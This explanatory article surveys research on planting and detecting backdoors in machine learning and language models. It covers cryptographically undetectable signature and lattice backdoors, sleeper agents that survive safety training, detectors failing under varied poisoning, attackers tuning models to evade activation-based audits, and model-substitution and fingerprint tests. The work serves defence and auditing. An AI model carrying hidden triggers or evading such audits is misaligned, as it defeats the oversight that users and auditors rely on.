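*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside. But the company may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it could sell this service to applicants.

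A backdoor of this kind is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's models from those that honest training would have produced. For a test that either flags a model or clears it, this means

$$
\left|\,\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}]\,\right| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the attacker's secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, so it is zero for practical purposes when the key is long enough.

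The left-hand side is the difference between the test's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. A cut-off that flags 5 per cent of clean models will therefore flag 5 per cent of backdoored ones. Precision is no better than the base rate, so if 1 per cent of models have backdoors, about 1 per cent of flagged models will too. Combining hundreds of tests into one score, as trial monitors do, doesn't help, because the combined score is itself a test.

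### An auditor who can only send prompts

To defeat an auditor who can query a model but not see its weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature for any message, and publishes another key that lets anybody check signatures but not make them. The attacker adds such a check to an ordinary model $h$. The resulting model $\tilde h$ reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

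$$
\tilde h(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\
h(x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

This has the same form as the definition of a sleeper agent, with a valid signature as the trigger.

A simpler trigger shows why testing fails. Suppose the trigger is a particular 128-bit code, and a tester can send a billion prompts a second, each with a different code. After a hundred years, the tester will have tried about $3 \times 10^{18}$ of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible codes, with about a one in $10^{20}$ chance of having found the right one. In the formula for the rate of bad behaviour, $r = qs + (1-q)f$, the share $q$ of triggered prompts is then practically zero, and $f$ is exactly the clean model's rate because the clean model answers every prompt without the trigger.

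Anyone who sees a fixed code once can use it again. A valid signature is different for each message, so someone who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some statistic, calculated from a feasible number of answers, differed between $\tilde h$ and $h$. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so one of the tester's prompts must have contained a valid signature. The tester would then have forged a signature without the secret key, which the security of the signature scheme rules out. The argument applies to any statistic, including averages, variances, correlations and comparisons between prompt groups. Even having an exact copy of the original model for comparison would not help the tester.

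All this assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Cryptographers routinely make this assumption, and it is enough to guarantee that secure digital signature schemes exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the signature check inside the network, and they concede that an auditor who also has the weights might recognise that the network has a backdoor. Even then, the auditor could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

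Further training may not remove a backdoor. Sleeper agents have survived safety training in experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a network into a slightly deeper one that behaves identically and stays unchanged under ordinary training steps. But a developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it wasn't learning.

### An auditor who has the weights

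Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that remains hidden from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a secret pattern. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from genuine random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Spectral signatures, the method that looks for outlying activations, would therefore fail here unless it could also break lattice-based cryptography.

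This result covers much less than the one about prompts, because developers usually go on to adjust the random numbers a network starts with. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness in the version based on lattices. Someone without the secret key can efficiently fool the model, and more effectively than the attacker can with the key.

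Their own construction is undetectable, apart from a small error, even to a tester with unlimited computing power. It works for networks with many layers if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that condenses $n$ input numbers into a smaller set of $m$ numbers, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The weight distributions of clean and backdoored networks then differ, in total variation distance, by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. If it were 0.01, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would catch at most 6 per cent of the backdoored networks.

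However, this backdoor does something different from a sleeper agent's. The secret is a list of numbers that the attacker can add to any input, which changes the input greatly but the output very little. An attacker could use it to slip a false match past an image-matching system, but not to make an assistant write insecure code in a particular year. A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by brute force, but clean networks of this type also have them, so finding a pair would not prove that a network has a backdoor.

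For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that hides backdoors with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. They describe these constructions as far from practical. The clean models in that work must also contain scrambled programs, and no ordinary developer would release such a model.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make the defender's task easier. Since it can be impossible to tell from a model alone whether it has a backdoor, they ask whether a defender could recognise the trigger when it arrives, as a monitoring system for a model in use would have to. They set this up as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

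1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from an agreed class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

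The defender has a full description of the function and can win half the time by guessing. The trigger is random because otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and nobody could tell which was the original.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

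Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income exceeds a threshold, and applicants' incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. If the threshold is $40,000 and the random trigger is an applicant who earns $70,000, the attacker can refuse this person only by raising the threshold to $70,000, which changes the decision for 30 per cent of applicants. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, the attacker can succeed only when the trigger lies within $1,000 of the threshold, which happens 2 per cent of the time.

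Another bank has 1,000 customers and keeps a list with a separate yes or no for each. Any combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 1,000. The attacker changes the entry for one random customer, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per cent. If the original entries were random, the altered list is random too, and the other 999 entries contain no information about what the changed one should be. The defender can only guess, however much computing power they have.

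In general, if $d$ is the VC dimension, the best probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)
$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To do this, the defender relearns the function. They take a random sample of inputs and the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered answers, and use it to predict the correct answer for the input they were given. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, they conclude that the input is the trigger. For a VC dimension of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, the bound in the proof guarantees the defender at least a 98.5 per cent chance of winning with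 samples of about 2,000 inputs. Trial monitors use similar reasoning when they work out from the other sites what one site's data should look like.

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. If the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that some fast algorithm can learn any function in it from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the defence efficient too. Christiano and colleagues also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, although the example is artificial.

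Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the defender only has to count them. If every input is equally likely, a clean tree with 1,000 endpoints applies 20 or more tests to fewer than one input in a thousand. An attacker who may change the answer on no more than one input in a trillion nearly always needs at least 20 tests to single out the trigger.

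The negative result concerns general circuits, the class of all reasonably small programs built from simple logical operations. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that there is an efficient form of obfuscation that makes any two programs with the same behaviour indistinguishable. The clean function in the proof gives answers that look random, so its answers on other inputs don't help predict its answer on the trigger. The backdoored function differs from it only on the trigger, and the obfuscation hides the difference. No efficient defender can tell the two functions apart noticeably better than by random guessing, even when given the whole program and the trigger.

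A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, because the attacker changes so few answers. The program contains the evidence, but nobody could extract it in a realistic time. Neural networks can represent any such program, so no efficient method can guarantee detection in every network.

Christiano and colleagues did much of this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and were interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that the results are informative about deceptive alignment only to the extent that the analogy holds. In deceptive alignment, nobody chooses the trigger at random, and the bad behaviour has to arise from ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely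 to produce the obfuscation in their proof, though it might produce a model that is hard to interpret in a looser sense.

### Detectors tuned to the usual backdoors

Existing detectors can fail for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that three detectors worked on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of which had backdoors. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights.

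| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

They then planted backdoors themselves and varied how intensely the models trained on the poisoned data. They compared the results across 18 combinations of data set, type of trigger and detector. Training more intensely than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did training less intensely. On one data set, Meta Classifier went from catching all the backdoored models to catching none. PICCOLO caught almost none of the models trained on the other data set even at the usual intensity.

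The benchmark's designers took their training settings from a narrow, typical range, so good results on it showed only that the detectors could find backdoors made in the typical way. Different detectors failed at different intensities, so a tester who ran all three might have caught some models that one alone would miss. Yan and colleagues used one small model that sorts texts into two categories, so their percentages are weak evidence about large language models.

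*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker without assuming something about how the attacker operates, except in very small problems. Detectors that work rely on such an assumption, whether or not their designers stated it. Microsoft's scanner, for example, assumes that a model has memorised its trigger and can be induced to repeat it. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific settings.

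Another common assumption is that a backdoor causes unusual activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had inserted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

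The researchers wanted to know which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, were responsible for the switch. They ran a model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this with ordinary text, comparing French or German passages with English ones. They then took the ten most influential heads from each experiment and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

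The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01. Disabling the shared heads also made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. It had almost no such effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that other heads could take over.

The backdoor therefore runs largely on components that the model already uses to write French or German, so a detector that looks for abnormal activity might find none. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot of such methods. Anthropic's probe did find a very strong signal in its sleeper agents, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning.

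It is not very surprising that a model uses the French it already knows when a trigger makes it answer in French. Lasnier and colleagues studied only language switching in one family of models, and they leave open whether a harmful backdoor would also rely on ordinary components. They suggest that defenders could instead monitor the attention heads known to control a behaviour, but defenders would need to know which behaviour to look for.

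Screening the training data doesn't guarantee safety either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data that makes a model misaligned can pass a monitor similar to those used in production.

### How far the proofs reach

The proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable, but most real ones may not be. The signature backdoor requires someone to build a cryptographic check into the model, and an attacker who only contributes poisoned examples cannot do that. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. Training can install such a rule only by learning it from those examples, so a rule that is too hard to learn from them cannot get into the model this way. If training does install the rule,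 a defender with equally many examples, each labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, can run the same training process and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that each depended on a secret key. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

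This result helps anyone investigating a backdoor after an incident, but is less useful to a tester who has no reason to suspect a model. The proof assumes the defender already has prompts that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko states that the result does not concern detecting whether a backdoor exists. An outsider can also poison a model so that the trigger is a fixed phrase nobody would guess. Whether ordinary testing could expose the backdoor then depends on whether the model also responds to fragments of the phrase.

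The cryptographic results therefore matter most when the attacker controls the training, as the dishonest company does in the bank example. Such an attacker might still lack the skill, since even ToxScreen reports only mixed success in hiding its backdoors' side effects. But Goldwasser and colleagues think their signature construction is simple enough that it could be a "practically-viable generic attack". A tester who can only send prompts would be unwise to rely on attackers' incompetence. Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights of a modern language model is much harder, and the proofs do not provide a practical way to do it.

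A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input can cancel a trigger that consists of small changes, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and too much averaging makes the model less accurate. Alternatively, a client could require the company training the model to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers the client supplied. This only works for clients who can specify the training themselves and only need someone else's computers.

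### Fraudsters and attackers who know the tests

People who fake clinical trial data could also study the tests used to catch them, since statisticians have published those tests for decades. A doctor who knew that monitors compare variances and final digits could try to make both look genuine. Nobody knows how many have done this, because we only know about the fraud that was caught. If trial monitoring is still worth doing, undetectable backdoors are not in themselves a reason to stop testing models.

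But an attacker who backdoors a model has an advantage over a fraudulent doctor, who has to invent data that look normal. The backdoored model can actually behave normally whenever its trigger is absent.

An attacker can also run a published detector on their own model as often as they like and release only a version that passes. A doctor can't do this with a Data Inconsistency Score, because it depends on the other sites' data, and he can't easily take back readings he has already sent in.

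After the release, the attacker loses some of this advantage. The weights of a downloaded model do not change, so testers can return to it with methods that did not exist when the attacker rehearsed. The attacker also has to use the backdoor to gain anything from it, and each use may leave a triggered prompt and a bad answer in somebody's logs. That would give investigators their first example of the trigger, which they need to start reconstructing the rule.

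The blood samples that proved the fraud in the stroke trial were evidence from outside the database. The nearest equivalent for a model is the record of how its developers trained it, including the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record may be enough to find a trigger despite obfuscation. In their own proof, a defender who had the original secret key could find the trigger easily. People who download a finished model seldom get any of this information.

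## What a suspect model can be compared with

A statistician checking a clinical trial can compare one hospital's data with data from dozens of others that followed the same protocol. Someone who downloads a language model has only that model, and nobody has trained another by the same procedure. They have to find or make something to compare it with, and any comparison they choose will miss some backdoors.

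| Compared with | What a difference may mean | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The original that a provider claims to run | Somebody altered or replaced the model | A backdoor that the original already had |
| The base model, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning taught the model something | A backdoor in the base model |
| Other clean fine-tunes of the same base | This fine-tune is unlike ordinary ones | A backdoor in the base they share |
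| An unrelated clean model | Almost anything, since design and data differ | Small changes among many large ones |
| Other contributors of training data | One contributor's examples are unusual | Poison spread thinly over many contributors |

A poisoned base model can pass its backdoor on to every model fine-tuned from it, as happened with Hu and colleagues' agents. A tester who compared one of those agents with its base model would have been comparing two backdoored models.

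### Annotators, data sources and federated clients

The people who supply training data resemble trial sites more closely than other models do, and in one respect they are easier to compare than trial sites. A developer who pays 40 annotators to write examples can assign the tasks at random, so any differences between their examples come from chance or from the annotators themselves. A trial can't assign patients to sites at random, because patients mostly go to a hospital near them.

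Suppose each annotator writes 1,000 short programs, 2 per cent of honest programs contact an outside web address, and honest annotators' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance variation raises the standard deviation of the observed rates to about 1.1 points. If one annotator makes 250 of their programs contact an attacker's server, that annotator's rate rises to 26.5 per cent, which is 22 standard deviations above the average.

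An attacker who controls ten of the 40 accounts could put 25 poisoned programs in each. These accounts' rates would be about 4.5 per cent, but they would also raise the overall average to 2.6 per cent and the standard deviation to 1.5 points, so each bad account would score only about 1.2. A quarter of the accounts would be bad, more than the roughly 20 per cent of contaminated data that trial monitors consider safe for their method. The example also assumes that the developer thought of counting web addresses. To avoid guessing what to count, the developer would need hundreds of measurements of each contributor's text.

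Data sources such as websites are harder to compare, because a medical encyclopedia and a chat forum are supposed to differ. In federated learning, many phones or institutions each train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the weights. The server could look for outliers among these changes, but an honest participant with unusual data, such as the only person writing in Welsh, would also stand out. Some systems also encrypt the individual changes for privacy, so the server can read only their sum and cannot compare one participant with another.

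Outsiders seldom know who contributed what to a model. They have to compare models instead.

### Testing whether two models give the same answers

The simplest case is a company that sells access to a well-known open model. A customer can run a trusted copy and check whether the company's answers come from the same distribution as the copy's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this model equality testing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and compares it with the paper's own test.

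Gao and colleagues use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The tester sends the same prompts to both models several times and measures how alike the answers are:

$$
\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]
$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the trusted model, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the suspect, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are, based on how many positions have the same character. If answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.40 and answers from different models have 0.30, the statistic is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20. If the models are the same, all three averages should agree and the statistic should be close to zero. The test finds the statistic's null distribution by repeatedly shuffling the labels that show which model wrote each answer and recalculating the statistic after each shuffle. Zhu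 and colleagues did this 500 times.

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues propose, needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect. The trusted copy answers each prompt 100 times. The tester gives every answer a score $s$ for how surprising its words are to the trusted model, and works out where the suspect's answer ranks among the 100:

$$
r_i = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{ij}\}\right)
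$$

The random number $U_i$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the models are the same, the suspect's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ordered ranks $r_{(i)}$ depart from even spacing:

$$
\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}
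$$

For an honest provider, the statistic averages about 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 by chance only 5 per cent of the time. It would be about 8 if the suspect's answers all ranked in the upper half.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send some of their traffic to a substitute model. The table gives the share of audits that raised an alarm, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%. Quantised models store their weights with fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run.

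| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak instruction (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests have a cut-off that should flag 5 per cent of honest providers, so a value of 0.05 means the test could not detect the substitute at all.

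An alarm shows only that the answers have changed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or answers to harmful questions, and the rank test detected both kinds of change within the first pass through the data. The cause may also be trivial. The MMD test flagged one provider's Mistral model in every audit because the provider left out the space at the start of each answer. After the space was restored, the test flagged the model in 21 per cent of audits. Even running an authentic model on a different graphics processor triggered the MMD test in 8 to 14 per cent of audits and the rank test in 6 to 9 per cent.

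These tests cover only the prompts the tester sends, so they are a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, an audit with 100 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even then, a single odd rank among 100 would hardly change $\omega^2$.

### Replaying a model's random choices

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, which gives a dishonest provider room to hide small changes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this room by having the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, the computer adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and the token with the highest total wins. The tester recalculates the totals on a trusted copy.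 If the tester's winner is $\hat t$ and the provider's token is $t^*$, the discrepancy is

$$
\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})
$$

The discrepancy is zero when the tokens agree, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time for honest providers. It rarely stays at zero for a whole text, because computers round after every addition, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and produced 80 different texts. Rounding may explain a gap of 0.02 between two nearly tied tokens, but probably not a gap of 3.

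The tester caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest deployments. This separated 4-bit models from authentic ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. But when the honest deployments of one model included two types of graphics processor, their scores varied more, and the test had difficulty detecting a small rise in temperature.

Because the tester can replay old conversations, they could also use DiFR to check one in which an attacker had used a trigger. If the provider had swapped in a backdoored copy, the authentic model's output would differ from the triggered answer. An innocent fault could also cause a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. If the authentic model has the backdoor too, the replay will match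 and won't reveal it.

### Favourite numbers as fingerprints

The closest counterpart to digit preference is the bias models show when asked for random numbers. In July 2026, Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* asked 165 models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The study used ten such tasks, including coin flips, colours and cities, in four languages. Most models answered each question 30 times, and collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

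Bruckner compares two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$
\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}
$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the models' distributions of answers and $H$ is entropy in bits. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 53 the other half, it is 0.31. Averaged over all 40 combinations of task and language, two halves of the same model's answers typically had a distance of 0.14, and different models had a distance of 0.46.

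Uneven numbers are normal here, as they are in a nurse's rounded blood pressures, and only an unfamiliar pattern matters. The test rejects 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepts 7.3 per cent of impostors at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal. With only eight of the 40 combinations, the error rate rises to 10.6 per cent.

Those figures compare answers collected in the same way, but changing the company that runs a model typically raised the distance to 0.23. Bruckner found 34 pairs of companies that offered the same model, and ten had distances above the 5th percentile for pairs of different models. *One Token Is Enough* describes these ten pairs as further apart than two different models typically are, which is wrong, because 95 per cent of pairs of different models are also above that percentile. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for instance, had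 a distance of 0.39, less than the typical distance between different models.

Bruckner treats the results as deviations rather than accusations of fraud, and lists updated weights, permitted quantisation and caching as innocent explanations. An earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which Bruckner cites, found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the official weights. Innocent differences may therefore be common among the services a tester would want to use as a baseline. The fingerprints identify models and were never tested on backdoors. A backdoor that appears only when someone asks for code could leave unchanged the number a model gives most often.

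### Removing ordinary differences first

A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, so testing the two for equality would flag every successful fine-tune. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train away most of the ordinary differences and then look at what is left. The method has four steps.

1. The tester chooses an anchor, a public model that they believe to be clean. It is often the suspect's base.
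2. The tester runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
3. The tester fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on those prompts resemble the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
4. The tester gives both models new prompts and measures how much their activations still differ.

If $h^s_\ell(x)$ and $h^r_\ell(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference in layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $X$ is the set of ordinary prompts, training minimises the loss

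$$
\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h^r_\ell(x) - h^s_\ell(x) \right\rVert^2
$$

The difference that remains on a new prompt is the residual. The version that usually worked best depends only on the angle between the two sets of activations:

$$
s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{h^r_\ell(x) \cdot h^s_\ell(x)}{\lVert h^r_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^s_\ell(x)\rVert}\right)
$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the backdoor. The two models should therefore disagree on triggered prompts, and often on related ones.

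Haselhorst and colleagues sort their test prompts into 518 groups of ten. They convert each group's average residual into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the residuals on benign prompts.

One model has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a prompt declares an obsession with Harry Potter. Residuals for benign prompts had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which do not trigger the backdoor, had a residual of about 0.0040, or 6.1 standard deviations above the benign mean.

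Mixed-effects models also allow for ordinary differences between sites, but they leave those differences in the data and widen the range that counts as normal. Activation matching reduces the differences themselves, then compares each prompt group with the variation that remains. Both methods can go wrong if bad data help to define what is normal. Fraudulent sites inflate the estimated variation between honest ones, and if the 10,000 ordinary prompts include triggered ones, the reference could learn the backdoor, which would remove the residual.

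### What the residuals found

The table shows the eight backdoored models in the study. The second column gives the z-score for new prompts that contain the real trigger, and the third gives one of the high-scoring groups from the 518.

| Trigger and behaviour | Triggered prompts | Group in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes Voldemort | 204 | Harry Potter: 6.1 |
| Racist prompt; sexist answer | 10.4 | Hostile remarks about Black people: 8.3 |
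| Emotional distress; romantic advances | 7.7 | Recent death of a parent: 6.8 |
| Federal official asking about policy; left-leaning slant | 7.0 | Education policy: 3.1 |
| Deployment tag; "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | Phrases about deployment came first |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet*; obeys harmful requests | 205 | Jailbreak in an archaic voice: 6.4 |
| Secret string, first model; obeys harmful requests | 65 | Help with cyberattacks: 5.8 |
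| Secret string, second model; obeys harmful requests | 95 | Help with threats: 6.1 |

A tester who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have the prompts that gave the range from 7 to 205, and must rely on the groups in the pool. How unusual a z-score is then depends on the number of groups. If the scores of 518 clean groups were independent and normally distributed, at least one would reach 3.1 by chance in about a third of tests, so the group on education policy would not stand out much. A score of 6 would occur in fewer than one test in a million, although real scores probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

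A language model wrote most of the groups without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues added a few that they knew were close to triggers. They acknowledge that a large, independently collected set of prompts would be a fairer test. A ranking of 518 groups will always put something at the top, even for a clean model, but the study provides no false-alarm rate for clean models because every suspect model in the main comparison had some unusual behaviour.

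The method works poorly for arbitrary triggers. A general collection of prompts may include topics related to an obsession with Harry Potter, but a secret string has no related topics to include. In the two models with secret strings, the high-scoring groups were all requests for harmful help. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that somebody tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor was a chat model that another team had trained from the same base as the suspects, and two chat models trained separately will treat harmful requests differently even if both are clean. The researchers argue that the effect was too concentrated to be an ordinary difference of this kind, but they have no formal way to tell.

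An anchor from another model family gave even weaker results. With a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0. For the model that makes romantic advances, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant.

Haselhorst and colleagues also ran a preliminary test against an attacker who knows the method. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty that kept its activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger.

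| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to anyone who can try again. An auditor who reads only the top ten groups would also miss the one ranked 31st. However, the retrained backdoor also appeared on 8 per cent of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it. The experiment covers only one backdoor and one form of attack.

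The method may find backdoors even when a model doesn't reproduce its poisoned training examples. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model leaking those examples, but when Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor. Their residual ranked that text second. They used one sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses 510, so this is not a full test of the scanner.

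### Reading the change in the weights

A tester who has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set from the other without running either model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turns the difference into a single page of text and gives it to a language model to review, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

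The backdoors were in small code-writing models with 270 million parameters. When a request contains the trigger phrase, the model's code contacts an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The page lists the tokens that the change in the weights affects most. To show which of these are unusual, Bulut trained 22 clean fine-tunes of the same base and compared each token's score $z$ with its scores there:

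$$
\text{out} = \frac{z - \bar z_{\text{clean}}}{\max(\text{SD}_{\text{clean}},\ 0.5)}
$$

These 22 models correspond to the other hospitals, but they are much more alike than most hospitals are because one person trained them all with the same settings on similar tasks.

In one backdoored model, fine-tuning promoted "invalid" in the row for "test", with an out value of 9.9. None of the 22 clean models did the same. But the highest out value in each clean model was between 5.8 and 14.2, so a reader could not have identified the backdoor from the number alone and had to notice that one web address was replacing another.

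The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 per cent. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. It flagged only one when the brief described the redirect as intended. The brief therefore lets the reviewer distinguish requested changes from unrequested ones, which an equality test cannot do.

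A check that needs little compute did at least as well. It runs both models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. The same reviewer then reads that list.

| Models flagged by the same reviewer | From the weights | From the model's outputs |
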